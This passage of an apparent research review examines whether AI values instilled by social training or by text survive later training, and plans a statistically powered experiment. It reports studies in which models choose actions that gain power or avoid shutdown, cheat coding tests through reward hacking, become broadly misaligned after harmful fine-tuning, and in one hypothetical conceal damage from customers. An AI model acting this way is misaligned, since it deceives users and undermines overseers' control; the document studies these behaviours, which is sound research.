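Both predicting networks followed the rule almost perfectly before the second phase. Without replay, they had stopped following it by the first recorded measurement, after about a third of an exposure per situation. Learning rates ten times lower preserved the rule for at most a few exposures.

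The predicting network with full replay also behaved much as the formula predicts when the researchers varied the amount of earlier training. With about 14, 139 and 1,389 earlier exposures to each situation, the network reversed after 15, 129 and 1,197 contrary ones, respectively, and its first violation was likely after 6, 16 and 48. Without replay, the corresponding figures were 1 and 2 regardless of the amount of earlier training. Replaying only the latest 2,000 observations gave some protection, but the network still reversed roughly twenty times faster than when it could replay its whole history.

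If a system keeps receiving social experience or data during later training, it is hard to credit the persistence of its values to the original social training. A laboratory might reasonably let its socially trained courier keep living in the town while it learns route planning, or mix some old conversations into the later training to keep its dialogue fluent. If the text arm gets none of its old documents, the social arm may stay honest longer because of the retained data alone. A store of past complaints that the courier can consult before each report would have a similar effect without any training.

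Developers often use a less obvious form of retention in reinforcement learning for language models. They add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy from the start of the training phase. If that copy is honest, the penalty would discourage the courier from becoming less honest. Brennan and colleagues expect a stronger penalty to make good conduct last longer and propose to test this.

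Each arm should therefore go through the later training twice, once without any of its old data and once with some of it mixed in (replay). The share of replayed data, perhaps 5 per cent, should be the same for both arms, and the penalty should be equally strong in all four cases. If the disposition lasts longer in the social arm than in the text arm both with and without replay, replay can't explain the difference. If it lasts longer only when the social arm alone has replay, the difference comes from replay rather than social training.

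Brennan and colleagues did not test a language model, and a model with billions of parameters may have far more room to learn something new without overwriting what it had already learned. They propose an experiment on an openly available language model that would vary the order of the two phases and the use of replay.

### What text alone achieves

Some language models have kept a disposition through later training without replay of the text that produced it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model's training data included synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems act well in high-stakes situations. Another model's data included documents about AI systems that act badly, and a baseline model's data included neither.

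The test asked each model, addressed as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions. The misaligned action typically gave the model more power or protected it from shutdown. Before any fine-tuning, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. On questions from a textbook for which nobody had written matching documents, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent.

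All the models then received the same fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the good examples. The model that had read about misbehaving AI systems was worse than the baseline before fine-tuning, at 51 per cent, but better afterwards. The models' ranking can therefore change during later training, even when that training is identical. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

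They next tested benign later training, using 1.86 million conversations of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, with none of the documents about AI conduct. All the models stayed at roughly the levels they had reached after fine-tuning. So not every kind of later training causes the collapse that Brennan and colleagues saw in their networks without replay, although those networks went through a phase that rewarded violations and these models did not.

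The test was fairly gentle. The multiple-choice questions in the later phase came from data the models had already seen, so the models had little new to learn from them and got more practice in the test's format. The choices also required no sacrifice. Each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind, so their error bars reflect changes in prompt wording, not differences between training runs. Still, a drop from 34 to 9 per cent is large, and the models acquired the disposition from text.

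Another comparison bears on the claim that values must come early. Tice and colleagues trained another model with the good examples only in the last billion tokens before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it chose the misaligned action in 15.2 per cent of cases, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such examples throughout, even with less than a tenth as many examples. With only one run of each model, the 2-point difference could easily be noise. Early exposure may help a disposition last, but this comparison gives little reason to expect a large effect.

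### Compassion after helpfulness and coding

Other text-trained values have proved more fragile. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic documents expressing compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 general requests with helpful answers and a second on 5,000 programming exercises. They trained two more copies by reinforcement learning, using 1,500 prompts of each kind. The table shows scores on the 30 English questions of ANIMA, the test of compassion toward animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh had used before.

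| Later training | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, helpfulness | 35.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, coding | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, coding | 30.3 |

Supervised training on helpful answers lowered the compassion score by about 25 points, while the same amount of supervised training on coding made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, both the helpfulness-trained and coding-trained copies scored well below the starting model, so training on coding did not always preserve compassion. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training does more damage because it uses the same internal representations as moral judgement, but they did not examine those representations.

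The drop may also reflect a broader change than a loss of compassion. On ANIMA's control questions, the model trained on helpful answers scored 22 per cent, compared with 56 for the starting model and 78 for the one trained on code. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with a general loss of ability. In one example, a landowner asks how to manage a herd of wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model answers in a few sentences, recommending a cull, and scores zero. The coding-trained model sets out several options with their ethical drawbacks and gets full marks. A habit of giving brief, practical answers could therefore lower a model's score regardless of how it would treat an animal in its care.

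Another weakness in comparing the two reinforcement-learning runs is that they used different models to score the answers. The experiment also lacks a third kind of later training, such as mathematics, that could show whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually harmful. Every copy was trained on the compassion documents. Without a control that wasn't, the experiment can't distinguish losing what those documents taught from losing any concern for animals Llama already had.

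Such scores can be unstable. In a second test, of general moral reasoning, the coding-trained model led the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points on 67 English questions. In a separate run that also included Malay and Hindi, its lead on the same English questions was 2.8 points and not statistically significant. Seawell and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to the models' poor Hindi, but that can't explain the smaller lead in English.

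### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Tice and colleagues' benign training was mostly unrelated to the conduct they tested, and so was the coding data in the other study. In both cases, supervised training on such material left the disposition roughly unchanged. The large loss came from training on how to answer open-ended requests, which is also what ANIMA tests. Tice and colleagues' models kept their advantage after fine-tuning that included ordinary conversations, but their test was a choice between two written options, which is less sensitive to changes in style than a free answer.

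The amount of text could also matter. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples, spread over all of pretraining. If the 3,000 compassion documents were as long as those in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier study, they would come to about 6 million tokens, roughly a thousandth as much. But the compassion study also used much less later training, so the difference in quantity may not explain the difference in durability. One laboratory could settle this by training the same model on equal amounts of text for each value, then applying each kind of later training and both kinds of test.

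Tice and colleagues also discuss a 2025 claim by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They saw no such reversion in their own models, since benign training did not move the baseline back toward the 45 per cent of misaligned choices it had made before fine-tuning. But they tried only one mixture of later training, on models far smaller than commercial ones, and they report that Ji and colleagues found the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining.

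If the claim is true, later training in the courier experiment would weaken both what the town taught and what the value-dense documents taught, because both arms start from a pretrained model. Only an arm that had those documents throughout pretraining would benefit from the tendency to revert. The coding result in *Helpfulness Hurts* is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since compassion that the model acquired after pretraining survived supervised coding practice. The losses under reinforcement learning are compatible with the claim but have other possible explanations.

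### Harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the disposition survives harmful training. They took a model they had trained on beneficial traits and a model that had received no reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores then fell on evaluations where higher is better.

| Evaluation | Trait-trained model | Comparison model |
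|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Misalignment | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Alignment questions | −0.07 | −0.46 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | −0.16 | −0.27 |

Both models became much worse at medical advice, as intended. The comparison model also became much worse outside medicine, while the trait-trained model changed far less. Their HealthBench scores fell by nearly the same amount, so the trait-trained model learning less of the harmful medical behavior probably doesn't fully explain the difference outside medicine. The drops differed more on HealthBench Professional, so it could still explain part of the difference.

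Jagadeesh and colleagues note that this comparison model was not the compute-matched baseline used in the rest of their study. Any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's behavior harder to change, whatever traits it rewarded. The models had also been trained differently beforehand, so they may have started at different scores, and equal drops from different starting scores can mean different things. Repeating the fine-tuning with the compute-matched baseline would answer the main objection.

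They did use that baseline when testing the effect of adversarial prompts. An instruction to play a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. With computation equal, the trait-trained model's score therefore fell less. But a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so resistance to prompts doesn't establish resistance to training.

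Text gave no comparable protection to the models that Tice and colleagues trained. They fine-tuned all four of their main models on subtly bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Every one became misaligned well beyond those subjects, including the model trained on many examples of good conduct. This contrast with the OpenAI model does not establish that training through action and reward makes a value more durable than training on text does. The two studies differ in the size and ability of their models, the fine-tuning data and the tests, and the OpenAI model's partner was a scoring system. The contrast is still a good reason to run the courier experiment, which would remove those differences.

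### When the value was wrong

Persistence is desirable only if the value is good, and the reversal formula applies equally to bad values. An agent that starts in an environment where only the task counts will break the rule with probability 0.67 after one exposure and 0.99 after 100. After those 100 exposures, it takes about 100 good lessons to bring the probability back to 0.5.

Brennan and colleagues also trained their networks in this order, and found that replay, which had helped preserve good conduct, also made bad conduct harder to correct. They first gave the networks about 14 exposures to each situation with rewards only for the task. The predicting network with full replay still broke the strict rule about 10 per cent of the time after 139 later exposures that rewarded keeping it. The network without replay broke it less than 10 per cent of the time within about 30 rounds, which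 is less than one exposure per situation.

The rule itself can also be wrong. Suppose a designer believes that people never want a certain action, and builds in a reluctance equivalent to 10,000 observations. If the designer is right, the agent can expect 0.014 violations in 139 exposures, compared with 4.5 for an agent that starts without a preference. If people actually want the action 5 per cent of the time, the reluctant agent adapts very slowly. In a version of the model where a deployment of 100 copies ends as soon as none of them takes an action people wanted, the deployment lasts 139 exposures with probability 0.92 if the agent starts without a preference, and 0.001 if it starts reluctant. The gap is this large partly because a single missed opportunity ends the deployment, which is rarely the case in practice.

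The courier experiment can deliberately include a mistaken value. In one town, residents might thank couriers for hiding damage from elderly customers to spare them distress. Copies of both arms would learn this habit to the same level, the social arm through residents' thanks and the text arm through documents that praise it. The experimenters would then train the copies to tell those customers the truth, and plot the habit's decline the same way they plotted the decline of honesty. If the social arm takes four times as long as the text arm both to lose its honesty and to give up the concealment, it is slower to change in general. A developer who found an error in its social training would then need four times as much training to correct it.

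## Planning one full experiment and reading its outcomes

Brennan and colleagues end their paper with a plan for an experiment on an openly available language model. The plan covers much of what a test of durability needs, so it is a good starting point for a full design.

### A proposed experiment and its missing arms

In the plan by Brennan and colleagues, the model works on tasks in which an assigned goal conflicts with a rule of conduct. Training has two phases. In the social phase, human evaluations determine which action earns a reward. In the other, which they call a sandbox, the model earns the reward for completing the task by any means. Some copies of the model start with the social phase and others with the sandbox, and the length of each phase varies.

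As in their experiments with small networks, Brennan and colleagues would also vary the training objective (reinforcement learning or predicting the rewarded action) and the memory (with or without replay of the whole history). Combined with the two orders, these make eight conditions. When a reinforcement learner returns to an old situation, it chooses again, and the stored human judgement determines whether the new choice earns a reward.

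They would measure three things:

- how often the model breaks the rule as the value of the task rises beyond anything in training;
- how much sandbox training it takes to produce a first violation, and then to reverse the disposition;
- how much human feedback it takes to undo conduct that the model learned in the sandbox.

These measurements can show whether conduct learned from human feedback lasts, and whether replay makes it last longer. They can't show an advantage over text training, because no arm learns the rule from text. Even if the model keeps the rule through 900 contrary exposures, a model that had read documents about the rule might have kept it just as long or longer.

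The supervised condition can't replace a text arm. It resembles a yoked control because the model learns from a record of people's judgements without needing to act. But that record consists of labelled choices rather than ordinary documents. The supervised and reinforcement conditions also differ in training objective as well as participation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of participation.

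The plan therefore needs an arm trained on plain text, an arm trained on value-dense text, and a yoked learner with the same objective as the acting learner. All of them should then go through the same sandbox. For the courier, this means running the eight-cell factorial design alongside the two text arms.

### Why the training run is the unit

Suppose a laboratory trains one courier in each arm and tests both on 10,000 broken parcels. The social courier reports 73 per cent of them honestly and the text-trained courier 68 per cent. If the parcels were the only source of random variation, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, and a 5-point lead would be far too large to attribute to chance.

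But the hypothesis is about training methods, and those 20,000 reports come from only two models, one trained by each method. If the laboratory trained the social arm again with a new random seed, the new courier would have a different rate of honesty. If rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, two couriers from the same arm will differ by 5 points or more 38 per cent of the time.

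Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of chance. The variance of an arm's average score is

(σ² + v) / n,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, v is the variance that comes from testing each run on a limited number of items, and n is the number of runs. More test parcels reduce only v. With σ at 4 points and honesty near 70 per cent, the scores of single runs have a total standard deviation of 4.8 points with 300 parcels, 4.3 with 1,000 and 4.03 with 10,000. After the first thousand or so, only more training runs make much difference.

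Error bars that ignore variation between runs can be badly misleading. Knopov and Shvai simulated intervals that should have contained the true difference 95 per cent of the time but accounted only for the test items. When runs varied widely, the intervals contained the true difference about 53 per cent of the time, and averaging more runs did not help.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem, as useful and acceptable. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where it could cheat. They hoped the documents would stop the cheating from spreading into wider misconduct, but the models became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them.

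The error bars in their main chart treat test samples as the unit of analysis, and an appendix recalculates the result with one score per training run. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual division gives the largest difference, so an exact permutation test yields p = 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs in each of two arms, there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, and even a very large difference would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

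Fixing the seed may not remove the variation. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of more efficient fine-tuning, three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the training software's calculations were not fully repeatable.

### How many runs an arm needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the approximate number of runs per arm is

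n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference the experimenters want to detect. The table applies this formula to several values of σ.

| Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs per arm to detect 5 points | Smallest difference that three runs per arm can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 23 | 14 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 |

The formula assumes that σ is known, but experimenters have to estimate it from the same runs, so small experiments have less power than the table suggests. When σ is 4 points, 11 runs per arm give just under 80 per cent power and 12 give about 83 per cent. With three runs per arm, the experiment can detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

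The figure of 4 points is an assumption, and the nearest published figures come from other kinds of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on their reasoning test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This spread was larger than any effect they had been interpreting, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

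Variation also depends on what the experimenters measure. All three of those models almost always reasoned in Greek, but the share of questions on which they omitted the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations on ability tests over three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared pairs of runs trained to refuse certain requests. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8 points for needless refusals on one test.

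Jose and Stastny measured misconduct after reinforcement learning, so their runs are perhaps the closest precedent. The ranges they found suggest standard deviations of about 5 and 9 points on a 100-point scale. With that much variation, the courier experiment could easily need more than 10 runs per arm.

A pilot study would help, but a very small one can be worse than a guess. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation from three runs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. In *AQLoRA*, one method's estimated variance was 71 times the other's after three runs of each, but only 1.9 times after a fourth run.

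Knopov and Shvai found that planning from an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance makes it much less likely that the main experiment will be too small. Suppose a pilot with five runs in each of two arms gives a standard deviation of 4 points. The 80 per cent upper bound on that standard deviation is about 5.3 points, and using it raises the number of runs needed in each arm from 10 to 18.

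The experimenters can also reduce some of the noise without training more models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints, which smooths out short-term fluctuations. The courier experiment could do the same in every arm.

### Showing that there is no advantage

To establish that social training has no advantage, the experimenters need an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance, here 5 points, because a non-significant difference isn't enough. They have to reject both the hypothesis that the social arm leads by 5 points or more and the hypothesis that the text arm does. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −5 and 5.

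With 12 runs an arm and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 90 per cent interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the observed difference. If the social arm leads by 1 point, the interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8, which is within the equivalence margin, so the arms count as equivalent. If it leads by 3 points, the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8, which extends beyond the margin, so the test doesn't show equivalence. The 3-point result is inconclusive, because the wider 95 per cent interval includes zero and the difference is therefore not significant at the 5 per cent level.

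For two arms that are truly equal, Knopov and Shvai give the number of runs per arm as

n ≥ 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.28)² / δ²,

where δ is the margin and the power is 80 per cent. With σ at 4 and δ at 5, this comes to 11, or 12 with a correction for small samples. Their own case study had the same ratio of variation to margin. It compared two ways of training an image model, with only two runs of each. They calculated that such an experiment would certify two identical methods as equivalent about 3 per cent of the time, whereas 12 runs of each would do so 80 per cent of the time.

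These numbers are minimums. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of runs needed depends on the distance between the true difference and the margin. If the social arm's true lead is 2 points, that distance is only 3 points, and the test needs about 22 runs per arm.

A wider margin needs fewer runs. For a margin of 10 points the formula gives only three, but Knopov and Shvai don't trust it below five runs and recommend at least that many. The experimenters should base the margin on how large an advantage would justify running a simulated town, not on how many runs they can manage. If they only want to rule out a social advantage of 5 points, and don't need to rule out an advantage for the text arm, a one-sided test needs about 8 runs per arm.

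All these tests also rely on results from one set of test deliveries. If that set happens to favor the social arm, additional training runs will make the estimate more precise but still biased. The experimenters should therefore use several test towns, preferably written by different people.

### Dividing the runs among the arms

The factorial design has eight cells with three training runs each, for a total of 24. Every run counts toward all three factors, so the experiment compares 12 runs with acting couriers to 12 with yoked ones, 12 with staged schedules to 12 with shuffled ones, and 12 in towns with sanctions to 12 in towns without. Two text arms of 12 runs each bring the total to 48.

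This allocation is weak in the most important comparison, because only six of the 24 couriers act for themselves in a town where residents object to bad conduct. Comparing those six runs with the 12 in the value-dense arm can detect a difference of about 5.6 points or more, by the simple formula. Adding three runs to each of the two cells that contain the six couriers would make the comparison 12 against 12 and bring the total to 54 runs.

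| Part of the experiment | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Eight cells, three runs each | 24 |
| Plain text | 12 |
| Value-dense text | 12 |
| Additional acting couriers with sanctions kept | 6 |

Estimating interactions between factors takes far more runs than estimating the effect of a single factor. With three runs per cell, or 24 in total, the standard error is 1.6 points for the effect of a single factor and 3.3 points for the estimate of how much more acting helps when residents object. Halving the larger error would take four times as many runs, or 96. With 24 runs, the experiment would detect the 9-point interaction in the invented factorial results only about three times in four.

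Comparing scores from the same run requires fewer runs. Every courier can take both the familiar and the unfamiliar tests, so the experimenters can calculate how far each one's score drops and compare the drops between arms. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the drops have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and twelve runs an arm are more than enough to detect a 5-point difference in how well the arms generalise. The same approach works for persistence, with each courier's score before the later training as its baseline.

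If the experimenters put four copies of each of 12 couriers through four kinds of later training, they still have only 12 independent couriers. A yoked learner also isn't fully independent of the courier whose record it trained on, because an unusual record affects both. This dependence makes comparisons within a pair more precise, but it makes the estimates for order and sanctions less precise. If scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors of those estimates rise by about a fifth.

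With the 1-billion-parameter learner and 70-billion-parameter simulator from the earlier calculation, the 54 runs would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations. The 18 acting couriers account for most of this, because each one needs its own conversations. The total is about 1 per cent of the computation needed to pretrain the simulator.

### Many tests and a plan registered in advance

An experiment with five target values and four kinds of test produces 20 comparisons between the social arm and the value-dense arm. If the arms are equal and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent.

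Holm's method controls this risk. The experimenters sort the p-values from smallest to largest and require the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. But at the strictest threshold, detecting a 5-point difference with 80 per cent power takes about 19 runs per arm instead of 10. A better plan is to name one primary outcome for each hypothesis, such as honest reporting in an unfamiliar town for the efficiency hypothesis, and treat the other results as exploratory.

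Some conclusions need no correction for multiple testing because they require several results at once. The conclusion that acting matters, for example, requires the social arm to beat both the value-dense arm and its own yoked control. If either advantage is absent, the chance of finding both significant is at most 5 per cent. Requiring both results also lowers power. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance, the chance that both do could be as low as 60 per cent.

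The experimenters should register the plan publicly before the main runs. It should state the hypotheses, primary outcomes, equivalence margin, number of runs, rule for excluding failed runs, and how they will interpret each pattern of results. The number of runs should be fixed in advance because a laboratory might otherwise stop as soon as it gets the result it wants. If it tests for a difference after 3, 6, 9 and 12 runs per arm and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5 to about 13 per cent.

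Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered some of their predictions, and their results show why this is useful. They had predicted that selecting training examples by the structure of their reasoning would beat random selection by more than 2 points, but the difference was half a point. They also set a target for how often reinforcement learning would make the model obey an instruction to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points, which they could easily have presented as a success, but they reported that it had missed the target.

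A difference in tuning can look like a difference between methods, even after many runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, on labelling prompts safe or unsafe. The study followed a plan fixed in advance and used up to 15 seeds per condition, enough to test equivalence. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points at the learning rates originally specified. On one of the two model designs, the researchers then chose both learning rates by the same search, and the methods were equivalent within a margin fixed beforehand.

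### Reading the outcomes

The table shows how to interpret the main patterns. "Equals" means the arms passed an equivalence test, and "beats" means the difference was significant.

| Pattern | Reading | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Social beats plain text but equals value-dense text | Aiming the training at the value produced the gain, and social experience added nothing detectable | Did both arms get the same tuning? |
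| Social beats value-dense text but equals its yoked control | A record of other people's reactions is enough, and acting is unnecessary | Does the training objective explain the lead over text? |
| Social beats value-dense text and its yoked control | Learning from its own conduct helps the model acquire the value | Does the result hold with a different model playing the residents? |
| Social leads at first, but the gain disappears as the amount of text grows | Social training is more efficient, but text can instil the value too | Were the additional documents new? |
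| The gain appears only in familiar situations | The courier learned what its own town expects | Is the drop significantly larger than in the text arm? |
| The gain persists only with replay | The retained data preserve the value | Did the text arm have replay of its own documents? |
| Social and value-dense text start equal, but social lasts longer | The durability hypothesis is right and the efficiency hypothesis wrong | Did both arms learn the later task equally well? |
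| All arms are equivalent | Social training has no advantage as large as the margin under these conditions | Did either kind of value training have any effect? |
| The intervals are too wide for either verdict | The experiment has not answered the question | How many more runs would a new experiment need? |

A null result is most informative when the social and value-dense arms perform equally well and both beat plain text. This result would show that the experiment could detect the effect of training on a value, and that social experience added nothing to that effect. If plain text does just as well, the models may have been honest from the start, or neither treatment may have worked. The manipulation check on the social arm helps distinguish these cases.

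Experimenters can easily conclude by mistake that a gain appears only in familiar situations. Suppose the social arm leads by 6 points in its own town (p = 0.01) and by 4 points in a new one (p = 0.08). Only the first lead is significant, but the 2-point difference between them could be chance, so the experimenters have to test that difference directly. *NormGym* offers a convenient measure of the drop between settings for the invented norm, but its three test episodes in each setting all rely on one final guess, so they are not three independent attempts at learning the norm.

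Some gains disappear on prompts that differ from those in training. On prompts like those in training, the 400-million-parameter models that Alderete and colleagues trained did better than an 8-billion-parameter model without that training, but on adversarial prompts they did 8 to 23 points worse.

Equal scores at the end of training are also weak evidence that the values will last equally well. The documents had worked by every behavioural measure that Jose and Stastny used, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But it became more misaligned after it learned to cheat. In another test, documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning did shape what the model later learned. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but not override the one pretraining had already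 formed between cheating and bad character.

If they are right, text may do better against social training on green parcels, where pretraining left no association to override, than on a value that conflicts with what the model already learned. This is only a prediction for the courier experiment, because they tested just one model and one set of coding tasks.

Durability also depends on the kind of later training. Baines and colleagues describe the evidence on value-dense documents as mixed. In one study, the documents' effects persisted through reinforcement learning, while in another they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason at length. Researchers should therefore state which kind of later training their conclusions about durability apply to.

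### Small models and large ones

A supporter of either side could object that results from a 1-billion-parameter courier may not hold for a commercial model hundreds of times larger. Some effects do appear mainly in large models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, that were trained to write insecure code, 11 of them in two separate runs. Only DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion) and Qwen3 (235 billion) showed a statistically significant increase in misalignment in both runs, so a laboratory limited to models of 4 or 8 billion parameters would have missed this effect.

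A model's size does not reliably predict its susceptibility to this kind of misalignment either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds no clear relation between the two across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. But each of the 104 combinations had only one run, so variation between runs could have hidden a relation.

Effects can also carry over only partly to larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines a short phase of training on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. The average benefit was stable across three runs (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points), but the effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points and also changed sign between model sizes. Someone who tested only grammar in one small model could have predicted either a benefit or a loss for larger ones.

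The best reply is to measure how the social arm's lead changes with model size. After the full experiment with the small learner, the experimenters can repeat only the social, value-dense and plain-text arms with learners of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. If the social arm's lead shrinks from 9 points to 6 and then 3, larger models are probably learning from text what smaller ones needed the town to learn. If the lead grows, the case for social training becomes stronger. Commercial models would still be far larger than any learner tested, so the trend could support a forecast about them but couldn't prove it.

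Replacing the 1-billion-parameter learner with a 12-billion-parameter one raises the total computation of a social run by only about half, because the simulator does most of it. The experimenters should still use at least five runs per arm at each size. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. If an arm had only one run, that run could be an outlier.

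### What a null result rules out

The other objection is that a null result counts against only the regime the experimenters tested. Perhaps the town was too small, the courier's childhood too short or the residents too unlike people. This is correct, and the same applies to the text arm. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that a larger or better-designed set of documents might have protected their model.

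But if supporters can always ask for a richer society after seeing the results, no experiment can count against their view. The experimenters can limit this by varying the amount of social training within the experiment. If couriers with 0.5, 2 and 8 billion tokens of town life are equally honest, and all passed the manipulation check, a supporter needs a specific reason to expect a different result at 32 billion.

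The experimenters can also involve both sides before training starts. Supporters of social training would design the town and choose the partners, and those who think text is enough would write the value-dense documents, within the same budget. Each side would then sign the table of outcomes and name the result that would change its mind. A supporter who believes that only human partners can pass on values should say so then, so that the experimenters can either put people in the town for some runs or leave that claim out of the test.
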